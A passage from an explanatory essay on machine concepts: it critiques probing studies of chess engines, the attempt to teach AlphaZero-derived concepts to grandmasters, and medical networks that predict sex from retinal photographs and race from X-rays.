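| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues also compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, at up to about 85%, and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. They conclude that the deep layers drift towards alien representations and that the model memorises patterns instead of understanding chess.

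Accuracy does fall in the deep layers, but this doesn't show that they use concepts foreign to humans. The last layers have to evaluate a move, and once the network has taken an open file into account, it may no longer need to represent it. AlphaZero's scores for material imbalance also fell in late layers, although material was the first human concept it learned.

The information may also still be there in a form that linear probes can't read. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this with a network that compressed a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuilt it almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe got worse at detecting from these numbers whether White had a queen. The numbers must still have contained this information, because a small neural-network probe could still read it and the network could still put the queen back on the board.

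Another possibility is that the probes read the wrong activations. The model has a separate list of activations for each of 79 positions in its input, and two of the three types of probe read only the list for the position used to evaluate the move. The third type read all 79 lists. Its accuracy also fell with depth, but this adds little evidence because its accuracy was poor to begin with, at 57% to 67% on ordinary chess.

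The high scores in early layers may also be partly misleading. If the model is evaluating a move by the f pawn, a probe might detect "advancing the f, g and h pawns" from the move alone. Probes on the raw input or an untrained network would help to rule this out, as they did for AlphaZero, but Lomasov and colleagues don't report either.

Other engines, though they play different games and have different architectures, show that human concepts don't always become harder to read in later layers. In the Hex program, concepts that could win the game immediately were easiest to read in the final layers, while longer-term ones were easiest to read in the middle. In both of the Go networks that Tomlin and colleagues studied, human Go terms were easiest to read in the later layers.

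The Chess960 result is also hard to interpret. Accuracy drops by 1.5 to 12 percentage points across the three types of probe, less than the 10–20% that Lomasov and colleagues give in their summary. It fell in all 18 comparisons, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But each concept has only 40 positions, so four positions account for ten percentage points, and different people labelled the two collections. A probe trained on ordinary chess may also have learned things that tend to accompany a concept there, as a probe for stripes can partly learn "animal". It would then do worse on Chess960 even if the model's own concept were general.

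Training the probes on Chess960 should avoid that last problem, but it leaves only about 32 training examples of each concept, with 1,024 activations to choose from. The low scores in the last column could therefore come from the model or from the shortage of data. Memorisation is a plausible explanation because the model plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, but the probes aren't strong evidence for it.

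### Tracing a missed checkmate

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, April 2026) starts from the network's own computation instead of a list of human concepts. The network is BT4, a 15-layer transformer from the Leela Chess Zero project. Without search, it solved 99.6% of the paper's mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of its mate-in-five puzzles.

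Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and an MLP, which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for both parts of every layer. The replacement for an MLP is a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Each replacement has 16,384 features and uses 30 of them per square, with about 490,000 features across all layers.

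The researchers named some features by looking at the squares where each feature was most active, then checked the names with explicit rules. They list 21 examples. One feature was active only on the opponent's knights. Another marked squares where the opposing queen threatened checkmate. It was right 67% of the time, but it was active for only 10% of such threats. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network divides this concept into finer ones. If so, "checkmate threat" is too broad a name for the feature, as A was for {1} in the world of eight inputs.

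Three chess players rated how consistent the features were, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. This supports the idea that superposition makes the neurons look less consistent than the concepts behind them.

The most demanding check was changing features to see whether the network chose a different move. In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gave a pawn capture on g7. The table shows how changing features affected the probability of the checkmate.

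| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the signal that White's bishop protects h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract the three bishop features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Add a feature meaning that Black's rook defends h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Subtract a later "queen exchange" feature at double strength | About 32% |

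The bishop and rook results make sense because the queen needs the bishop's protection, and the move would not be checkmate if the rook could capture the queen. Changing these features therefore had the effects one would expect from their names.

The explanation of why BT4 hesitated is less convincing. Lin and colleagues argue that the g2 pawn makes White's queen and king seem safe, so the network becomes too cautious. Removing the pawn or its feature raised the move's probability to over 90%, so the pawn clearly matters. But changing either of the two proposed links between the pawn and the decision had little effect. Subtracting the queen-exchange feature raised the move's probability by less than four points. Changing the other link lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by only about three points, whereas removing the pawn feature almost eliminated that capture. How the pawn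 affects the decision is still mostly unexplained.

The study also helps explain why probe scores can fall in late layers. Across 1,000 positions, the features that affected the chosen move became increasingly concentrated on the move's start and end squares in later layers. Features in the last layer included one for the destination of the chosen move and one for positions that the network evaluated as winning. These are ordinary human ideas, but a probe for knight outposts would not detect them.

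Much of the network remains untranslated. At every layer, the replacements captured more than 60% of the variation in the original output, but not all of it. The attention replacements did worst in the middle layers. Some features had no clear interpretation, including those that were active very often, and language models could not interpret features reliably. Lin and colleagues can't say whether the unexplained features are too complex for people, errors in the replacements, or parts of concepts that need several dimensions.

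### Why shared concepts don't reveal what else is there

AlphaZero's concepts are good evidence that a machine can become much stronger than people at chess while still sharing some of their concepts. It learned about material, mobility and king safety because they help to win games. It is therefore reasonable to look for familiar concepts in other strong systems. Researchers might also use these concepts to describe less familiar ones.

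But, as Schut and colleagues point out, people who study a machine through human concepts can find only the knowledge it shares with humans. An r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's score means that the probe predicted three quarters of the variance in that score. It doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is human or how much is unique to the machine.

In the Go study, Tomlin and colleagues probed both ELF OpenGo and a network that had learned to imitate moves from recorded games and played at the level of a good amateur. ELF OpenGo is far stronger, yet its scores for human terms were only slightly higher, and the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. The results therefore show little of what makes ELF OpenGo stronger.

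A program can improve without learning new concepts, either by searching further or by applying a familiar concept more accurately. Kramnik thought that AlphaZero improved between 64,000 and 128,000 training steps largely because it judged more accurately which attacks would succeed, which human players also try to do.

Like the unmatched units of image classifiers, the unexplained features may include familiar concepts that nobody has recognised yet, so counting them wouldn't measure the machine-only part either. To establish that a feature is machine-only, researchers would have to show that it helps the machine play and that strong players don't already know what it represents.

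## Extracting chess concepts that humans lacked

McGrath and colleagues had found many human concepts in AlphaZero, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then searched the same program for concepts that humans lacked. They described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and published a revised version in a journal in 2025. Their work is still the fullest attempt to extract concepts from a machine and teach them to people who didn't have them.

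Schut and colleagues give Move 37 as an example of the kind of knowledge they hoped to find. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026). A move that surprising could depend on an idea no human has or on a calculation no human could finish, and we can't tell which from a single position. A concept behind a move should help in other positions too, so Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero applies repeatedly. They chose chess partly because people have studied it for so long that it is fairly clear what players already know.

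### From a preferred line to a concept vector

AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play from a position and rates the others lower. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept, such as making White's pieces more active or avoiding the loss of a piece, often explains the choice. They look for a direction in activation space that is more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one.

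Let zₜ⁺ be a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ its activations after t moves of the rejected line. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T,

where T is the length of the lines and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Minimising this sum pushes most entries to zero, in keeping with the idea that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. If the chosen line is good because it avoids something, the inequality points the other way. A vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality, so a usable version has to require the chosen line to win by some margin.

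Suppose a layer has only three numbers. After the first move, the chosen line's activation minus the rejected line's is (2, 1, 0), and after the second move it is (2, −1, 1). If the required margin is 1, the vector (0.5, 0, 0) satisfies both inequalities, since 0.5 × 2 = 1 each time. The second number isn't enough alone because it is higher in the chosen line after the first move but lower after the second. The third isn't enough alone because it is the same in both lines after the first move. Only the first number is higher in the chosen line after both moves, so the method takes it as the candidate concept.

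The researchers add further inequalities by using rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one after one move, two moves and so on, so v is less likely to reflect an accident of one comparison. They also skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

However, finding a vector this way proves very little. Layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, and a line of 20 moves supplies at most a few hundred inequalities, so some vector will almost always satisfy them, whether or not AlphaZero has a reusable concept. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or apply only to a single position. The case for new concepts therefore depends on how they choose the starting positions and filter the results.

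The researchers first checked that the method could find concepts people already have. With labelled positions, its vectors scored 0.99 out of 1 for the presence of particular pieces and 0.76 for the concepts in Stockfish's formulas. These concepts can be read from a single position, but the new ones involve a sequence of moves, so the check only indirectly supports the search for new concepts.

The search used positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. Whatever explains the disagreement, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training, and it is unlikely to be something basic like the value of a queen.

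### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

The first filter is teachability. For each vector, the researchers look for other positions, which they call *prototypes*, where the same inequalities hold. If the vector stands for a real concept, a player who studies some of the prototypes should do better on the rest.

The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues choose the latest version whose preferred move matches the finished program's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. That version can play chess but apparently hasn't learned the concept. They then train it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and test it on prototypes it hasn't seen.

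After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students had improved as much as AlphaZero would have in 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. To test whether any good training material would have worked equally well, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's positions.

Students who studied random positions also improved less when tested on random positions than students who had studied the concept's prototypes. This counts slightly against the interpretation that the prototypes taught only one specific idea, which should not prepare students for random positions better than practice on random positions does. The prototypes may also work as general lessons, perhaps because they are harder or clearer than the average position.

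This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the rule that the student must agree with the teacher less than 20% of the time. Many of the rejected vectors may therefore have represented things that earlier versions already knew, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are impossible to teach.

Requiring concepts to be teachable makes sense in a study that aims to teach people, but it limits which concepts the study can find. A concept passes only if the student, a slightly less experienced player, can learn it from a few examples. A concept that depends on several other unfamiliar ones would probably fail, however useful it was to AlphaZero. The concepts that pass are therefore likely to be close to what learners can already grasp, and teaching them successfully gives little information about the concepts the filter removed.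 The student also shares AlphaZero's architecture and most of its training, so a concept that is easy for the student might still be hard for a person.

### Measuring novelty against human games

To decide which layers to search, the researchers compared the *rank* of AlphaZero's activations for its own games and for grandmasters' games. Rank is the number of independent directions in a set of activations. For example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the other two. The researchers used 17,184 positions, enough that the sample size did not limit the rank.

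| Part of the network | Rank for human games | Rank for AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games used about 5% more directions than human games at layer 19 and 3% more at layer 23, so Schut and colleagues searched those two layers. They treat the extra directions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

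The input row is meant to rule out the possibility that AlphaZero's games might simply contain more varied positions, but it is a fairly weak control. The rank of the input mostly reflects which pieces appear on which squares, while deeper layers respond to combinations of pieces. Two collections of games could have nearly the same input rank even if one had many more unusual combinations, so some of the extra directions could come from unusual positions that involve no new idea.

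The second filter scores each vector separately. The researchers extract the main directions in the activations for human games, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on, and the main directions for AlphaZero's games, u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on. They then measure how well the first k directions from each set can rebuild the concept vector. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

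where the sums run from 1 to k, and β and γ are the weights that make each error as small as possible. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the main human direction is (1, 0), it can rebuild the 0.6 but misses the 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0, 1), its error is 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

A vector passed if its score was positive for every value of k the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that remained after the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 initial vectors, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

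AlphaZero's network produced both sets of activations in this comparison, including the "human" set, so the score measures how AlphaZero encodes the games people play, not how people think about them. An idea that grandmasters know could be almost absent from the recorded games because they may seldom get the chance to use it, or may consider it and choose something safer.

The filter is also biased towards AlphaZero. The concept vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so we would expect the main directions from those games to reconstruct them slightly better even if the vectors represented ordinary ideas. The rule sets no minimum size for the difference, and nearly three quarters of the vectors passed. It would help to extract vectors from human games in the same way and see how many also count as novel.

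### Four grandmasters

The human learners were among the strongest players in the world. The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on the earlier study of AlphaZero, so at least one of the four knew its style of play well.

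Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles drawn from the prototypes. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts to them.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. The study's total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player includes the teaching round, which reused the first round's puzzles, so each player saw 24 or 32 different positions.

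| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24. The preprint gives only percentages, while the journal version adds the raw counts. The journal lists grandmaster 4's score after teaching as 7 of 15, or 47%, but gives the improvement as 6 percentage points. That improvement fits a score of 7 of 16, which matches the preprint's 44%, so the 15 is probably a misprint.

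The journal version also analyses the results by concept. Across 13 concepts, players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after teaching, with a reported standard error of 0.12. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

The standard error doesn't seem to fit this split. An average of 0.85 across 13 concepts means a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if we spread the gains as evenly as possible over the eight concepts, the standard error is about 0.32. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, whereas the printed figures imply about seven. A result 2.7 standard errors above zero would usually still count as statistically significant. A cruder test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives weaker evidence of improvement. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of ten changes would be gains about 5.5%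 of the time.

Grandmaster 1 also accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles. This player scored zero in the first round, so some of the improvement may just be recovery from bad luck.

### Two concepts, one of them learned

Schut and colleagues describe one concept in more detail than the others. Grandmaster 1 probably studied it, since the score on it rose from none of four puzzles to two of four. In one of the first puzzles, the player chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings out a bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero chooses 9.Bg5, which takes the bishop two squares further. Black can then drive the bishop back to e3 by advancing a pawn to h6, so White seems at first to have given Black a free pawn move.

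The point becomes clear several moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures the black pawn left there. Black then moves the other knight to g4, opening a bishop's attack on White's queen. Instead of moving the queen, White captures the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop together worth six. But White has the better position because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king exposed. White would be losing if that pawn were still on h7.

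A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move, and in one continuation it then offers a pawn on b4, right in front of its own king. Players normally avoid opening lines near their king, but here the sacrifice gives White more space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and afterwards called the plan "not natural". In one puzzle for this concept set after the teaching, AlphaZero plays 24.Bb3, another bishop move that captures nothing.

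Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, often by improving the placement of pieces. They say it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common, so they built a graph of how the concept's vector relates to concepts with human names. The vector was connected to White's space and to recapturing pieces, which is consistent with the examples but would also fit many other chess plans. Another concept is, very roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, though they warn that any such label oversimplifies.

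The preprint also describes a concept that a player did not learn to carry from one position to a later one. AlphaZero plays 33.g4 in the first position and 18.a4 in the second. Both moves are pawn advances that capture nothing, but on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game. We can't tell whether the player failed to grasp a concept that the positions share, whether the second puzzle was harder, or whether the vector groups positions that have nothing useful in common. The same doubt applies to the successful case, where the player still missed two of the four later puzzles.

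### What else could explain the improvement?

The study's most serious weakness is that it had no control group. Every player studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on the concepts that the final round tested. Nobody studied other AlphaZero positions for the same length of time and then took the same test. The researchers made this comparison only with their machine students, which learned less from random positions.

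The comparison matters because players could learn an easy general lesson from the puzzles. The researchers had selected positions where even a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a different move. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might reasonably conclude that the natural move is usually wrong and start looking for quiet, strange ones. That alone could raise the player's score on new puzzles, whatever concept they belonged to.

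Schut and colleagues raise this possibility in the journal version. They argue that top players should be less affected than weaker ones because they already search for non-obvious moves. This is reasonable, but a strong player still has to decide how long to spend on unnatural moves, and the teaching round was good evidence that these moves were worth more time. Teaching each player one concept and then testing them on that concept and an untaught one would show how much of the gain was specific to the taught concept, and it wouldn't require more grandmasters.

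Differences in puzzle difficulty also make the results harder to interpret. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference between the first and last rounds, but with only four puzzles per concept in each round, one or two hard ones can change the result for a concept. Each player also had different concepts, so we can't compare two players on the same one. The large gap between grandmasters 1 and 4 could come from the players, the concepts or the puzzles.

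The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is usually a reasonable standard, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, and in some puzzles only one plan keeps White's advantage. In other positions, two moves may be about equally good, and a player who found the second would be marked wrong. In one case in the preprint's appendix, a grandmaster disputed the move given as correct. A very strong program can also be plainly mistaken, as KataGo was when it was confident in lost positions. The study could have used a separate engine to check the disputed answers and credit good alternatives.

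The score therefore measures whether players came to agree with AlphaZero more often. That is good evidence of learning if AlphaZero's moves are better and the players understand the reasons. The players could explain what several of the moves were for, which suggests at least some understanding. But they commented on the solutions just after seeing AlphaZero's continuations, so an accurate explanation of one position doesn't prove that they had acquired a general concept.

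Schut and colleagues made more cautious claims in the journal version of their paper. In the abstract, they call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept, and they write in the paper that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. The figures for the ranks and filters did not change between versions.

### A missing concept or a missed calculation?

The Lichess post suggests that the grandmasters may already have had the concepts they needed. It argues that players often know the relevant idea and spot it on the board, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. For example, provoking a pawn to advance and weaken the king is a familiar idea, but to see that 9.Bg5 works, a player has to look several moves ahead and notice that White can let the queen be captured. AlphaZero might use much the same concepts and find the move because it calculates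 better.

The two positions, one with the pawn on h6 and the other with it on h7, support this reading. They are nearly identical, but White is better in one and losing in the other. A player couldn't tell which was which from a general rule about provoking weaknesses, and would have to calculate or recognise a very specific pattern.

Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. They exclude the first and group the other two as superhuman knowledge, so a new combination of familiar ideas can qualify.

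In the world of eight inputs, this would be like a machine using the category "A or C". The four human words can express that category, even if nobody had thought of combining those two, but they can't express "odd". The chess examples look more like "A or C". People can describe each idea in the 9.Bg5 line, but the grandmasters were surprised that the ideas worked together in that position. This may still be valuable new chess knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaZero has concepts that human vocabulary can't express.

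If calculation explains most of the difference, more thinking time should help the players nearly as much as the lessons did. If they learned a concept, the gain should appear mainly on positions that share its vector and should persist even when they have little time to calculate. The published study doesn't separate these two explanations, and its counts are too small to do so from the existing data.

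### Attempts to go further

No replication of the grandmaster study seems to have been published. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so repeating the search for concepts would require a different engine. The researchers withheld individual answers for privacy, but they published the prototypes they used, so another team could repeat the teaching part with new players and a control group.

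The nearest attempt, Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Much like Schut and colleagues, Poupart compared activations from chosen and rejected lines, but trained one sparse autoencoder on many pairs of lines instead of solving a separate problem for each concept. Some of the autoencoder's features were trained to represent what the two lines in a pair share, and the rest to represent how they differ.

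A linear probe that used all the features could barely tell chosen lines from rejected ones. When it assigned a position to a chosen line, it was right about 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This doesn't refute the AlphaZero result, because a concept that matters in one kind of position may be irrelevant in most others, and a single probe for all of them could do badly even if every concept were real. But the probe's poor accuracy suggests that there is no simple, general difference between good and bad lines for such methods to find.

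Poupart interpreted a few hand-picked features, including one related to protecting pieces and another to threats by rooks. Players already know both ideas. Poupart didn't filter the features for novelty or try to teach them to anyone, so the study shows only that comparing lines can be applied to another engine.

Press and Golubev use a language model to find ideas without using the engine's activations. The model proposes an idea as a short program that returns yes or no for any position, and keeps it if the result is "yes" more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a particular move, the method picks the ideas that best separate positions reached after that move from positions reached after a weaker one.

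A few examples can share a feature by chance, a problem that also affects concept vectors. Their test addresses this. In one position, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good continuations from the bad ones perfectly, but it had little to do with why Black was better. The researchers therefore also tested each idea on positions that followed the good line for a few moves and then went wrong. An idea's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups. The best language model scored 3.1% when asked directly for explanations and 29.6% with the new method.

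Fifteen titled players preferred the new method's explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the uncertainty range of 48.5% to 70.9% includes an even split. Many of the ideas were familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. A few were odd, including a rule that counts material only in a block of squares in the middle of the board. An odd rule could be a candidate for a concept people lack if it helps predict who is winning, and it has an exact definition, unlike AlphaZero's vectors. But a language model proposed the rule, and Press and Golubev do not claim that the engine uses it, so it isn't evidence of what the engine has learned.

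Go players have learned from engines without anyone extracting concepts for them. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, looks back on move 37 and cites a 2023 finding by Shin and colleagues that human players have improved because of the creative moves of superhuman programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in style across professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas depend on each other. When this value is high, a single move can affect much of the board.

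This measure was roughly stable until 2007, then rose, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals now come close to the level of one neural-network engine. AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation, since the rise began about eight years before its match with Lee Sedol, around the time earlier Go programs were improving. The change also doesn't identify a concept behind move 37. But professionals may have absorbed some of the engines' approach just by studying and practising with them. The four chess grandmasters might likewise have improved after studying any good selection of AlphaZero's games.

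## Scientific and medical models, where no expert holds the answer

Chess players can test a surprising move by playing on to see who wins. In medicine, a patient's records can confirm a network's prediction from a photograph or blood sample even when no specialist can explain how anyone could make that prediction. The predicted category usually has an ordinary name, such as "male" or "Alzheimer's disease". The missing concept, if there is one, is whatever in the photograph or blood indicates the category.

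### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They could not tell from such a photograph whether the patient was a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and found that the networks could tell almost every time.

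Their network predicted sex with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.97. This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three men score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two women score 0.6 and 0.2, then only one of the six possible pairs is in the wrong order, the man at 0.4 and the woman at 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where we put the threshold between "male" and "female".

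The networks scored 0.97 on 12,026 new patients from a British study and again on 999 from an American eye-screening service, so the result was not specific to one dataset. They also predicted age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with about seven for always guessing the average age. Other predictions were much weaker. The AUROC for smoking was 0.71, and estimates of body-mass index were barely better than guessing the average.

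Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that mattered for each prediction. Ophthalmologists then described what the maps highlighted in 100 photographs per prediction, without knowing which prediction they were looking at. The maps for age and blood pressure tended to highlight blood vessels, and those for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. But the maps came from smaller, less powerful networks that the researchers had trained for this purpose, so they may not apply to the networks that scored 0.97. Knowing the location is also only part of a translation, because the optic disc might matter for its size, colour, edge or something nobody has thought of measuring.

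Later studies disagree even on the location. A model by Korot, Pontikos and Liu identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased fovea, which suggests that the fovea matters. But accuracy could also have dropped because the disease disturbed the picture more generally.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, made the most careful attempt to get from a location on a heat map to a feature. They used heat maps as a source of guesses, which they tested separately. After training a network on photographs of healthy eyes, they studied its heat maps and altered photographs step by step to make the network's "male" or "female" output as strong as possible. In the "male" versions, thick tubes that looked like blood vessels appeared, and the optic discs stood out more.

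The team turned these observations into 14 hypotheses that a computer could test, such as that men's vessels have more branches. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. Men's eyes had a greater total length of vessels, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina and a darker area around the optic disc. The first three are closely related, so the five may amount to two or three separate discoveries.

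Testing the hypotheses on new photographs protects against reading too much into a heat map. It shows that the differences exist in people's eyes, but not that the network uses them. To test whether it does, the researchers would have to change the vessels or brightness in a photograph and see whether the prediction changed.

The researchers also taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, a participant saw one male and one female eye and picked the male one. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, both indistinguishable from guessing. The lesson took about 15 minutes and included a presentation and 50 practice pairs with the answers. Afterwards, both groups were right about 66% of the time, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal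 sex difference*.

Choosing between one man and one woman is the task AUROC measures, so we can compare people and networks on one scale, though only roughly because the photographs differ. The training figures come from *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers. The row for hand-made measurements comes from *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), which describes a formula that combines features eye doctors already measured, such as the paths of vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it.

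| Who or what made the judgement | Training photographs | AUROC, or share of pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before the lesson | – | 0.52 |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 50 practice pairs | About 0.66 |
| Network studied by Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.73 (0.66 on a second collection) |
| Hand-made measurements, young adults | – | 0.78 |
| Network by Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
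| Network by Poplin and colleagues | About 1.8 million | 0.97 |

After 15 minutes, the ophthalmologists performed almost as well as the network that had supplied the hypotheses, but that network was weak. The two strong networks learned from roughly 50 and 500 times as many photographs and may depend on features that the weak one never learned. So the explanation covers, at best, a network that missed most of the signal. Ipek Oruc, who led the study, told the Centre for Brain Health that the gap between 66% and 100% means more differences remain to be found. The score of 0.97 is better evidence for that, since people may also fall short of 100% by misjudging the known differences.

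As with the grandmasters, a control group would have helped. Every participant both heard the description and practised on labelled pairs, so we can't tell how much they would have learned from the pairs alone. If they learned mostly from practice, they may have picked up a cue that isn't among the five.

Every ophthalmologist already had the concepts of vessel length and brightness. The network led people to connect them with sex, much as AlphaZero's lines combined familiar chess ideas in an unfamiliar way. We don't yet know whether the rest of the signal consists of more connections like these or of something without a name. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still called the specific features behind sex prediction elusive and compared them to the unexplained moves of chess and Go programs.

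### Race in X-rays

In the retinal cases, researchers could measure the optic disc and blood vessels. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues had less to work with in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. Radiologists widely believed that nobody could identify race from medical images. The networks reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also did well on images from hospitals whose data was not used in training.

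The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. If the networks relied on body build, body-mass index alone should predict race fairly well, but its AUROC was 0.55. Diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61, and the networks did about as well as before on patients with no disease finding. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Average bone density differs between groups, so the team also dimmed the brightest parts of chest X-rays, where the bones are. The networks' AUROC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95.

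These tests are convincing evidence that the recorded measurements don't explain the result, but less convincing evidence that the body itself doesn't. Body-mass index is one number, and a chest X-ray shows the build of the chest in far more detail. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that many such features together might be partly responsible, but they could not find any particular feature of the images that explained the result.

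The signal did not seem to be in any one place either. In *Reading Race*, a preprint of the same work, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided chest X-rays into nine squares. Blanking out any one square hardly changed performance, leaving an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91. Networks that received only one square still scored between 0.60 and 0.88. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine detail, race remained predictable from images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

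In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues also ran a probe, though they don't call it one. They took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. It reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the network's activations carried a good deal of information about race, even though the network hadn't been trained to predict it. Running the same probe on an untrained network would help to show how much of that information came from learning to detect disease. The researchers conclude that networks are likely to use such cues in their medical decisions. A successful probe can't establish that, but the worry is reasonable, because if a network did use race to misdiagnose patients, a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice.

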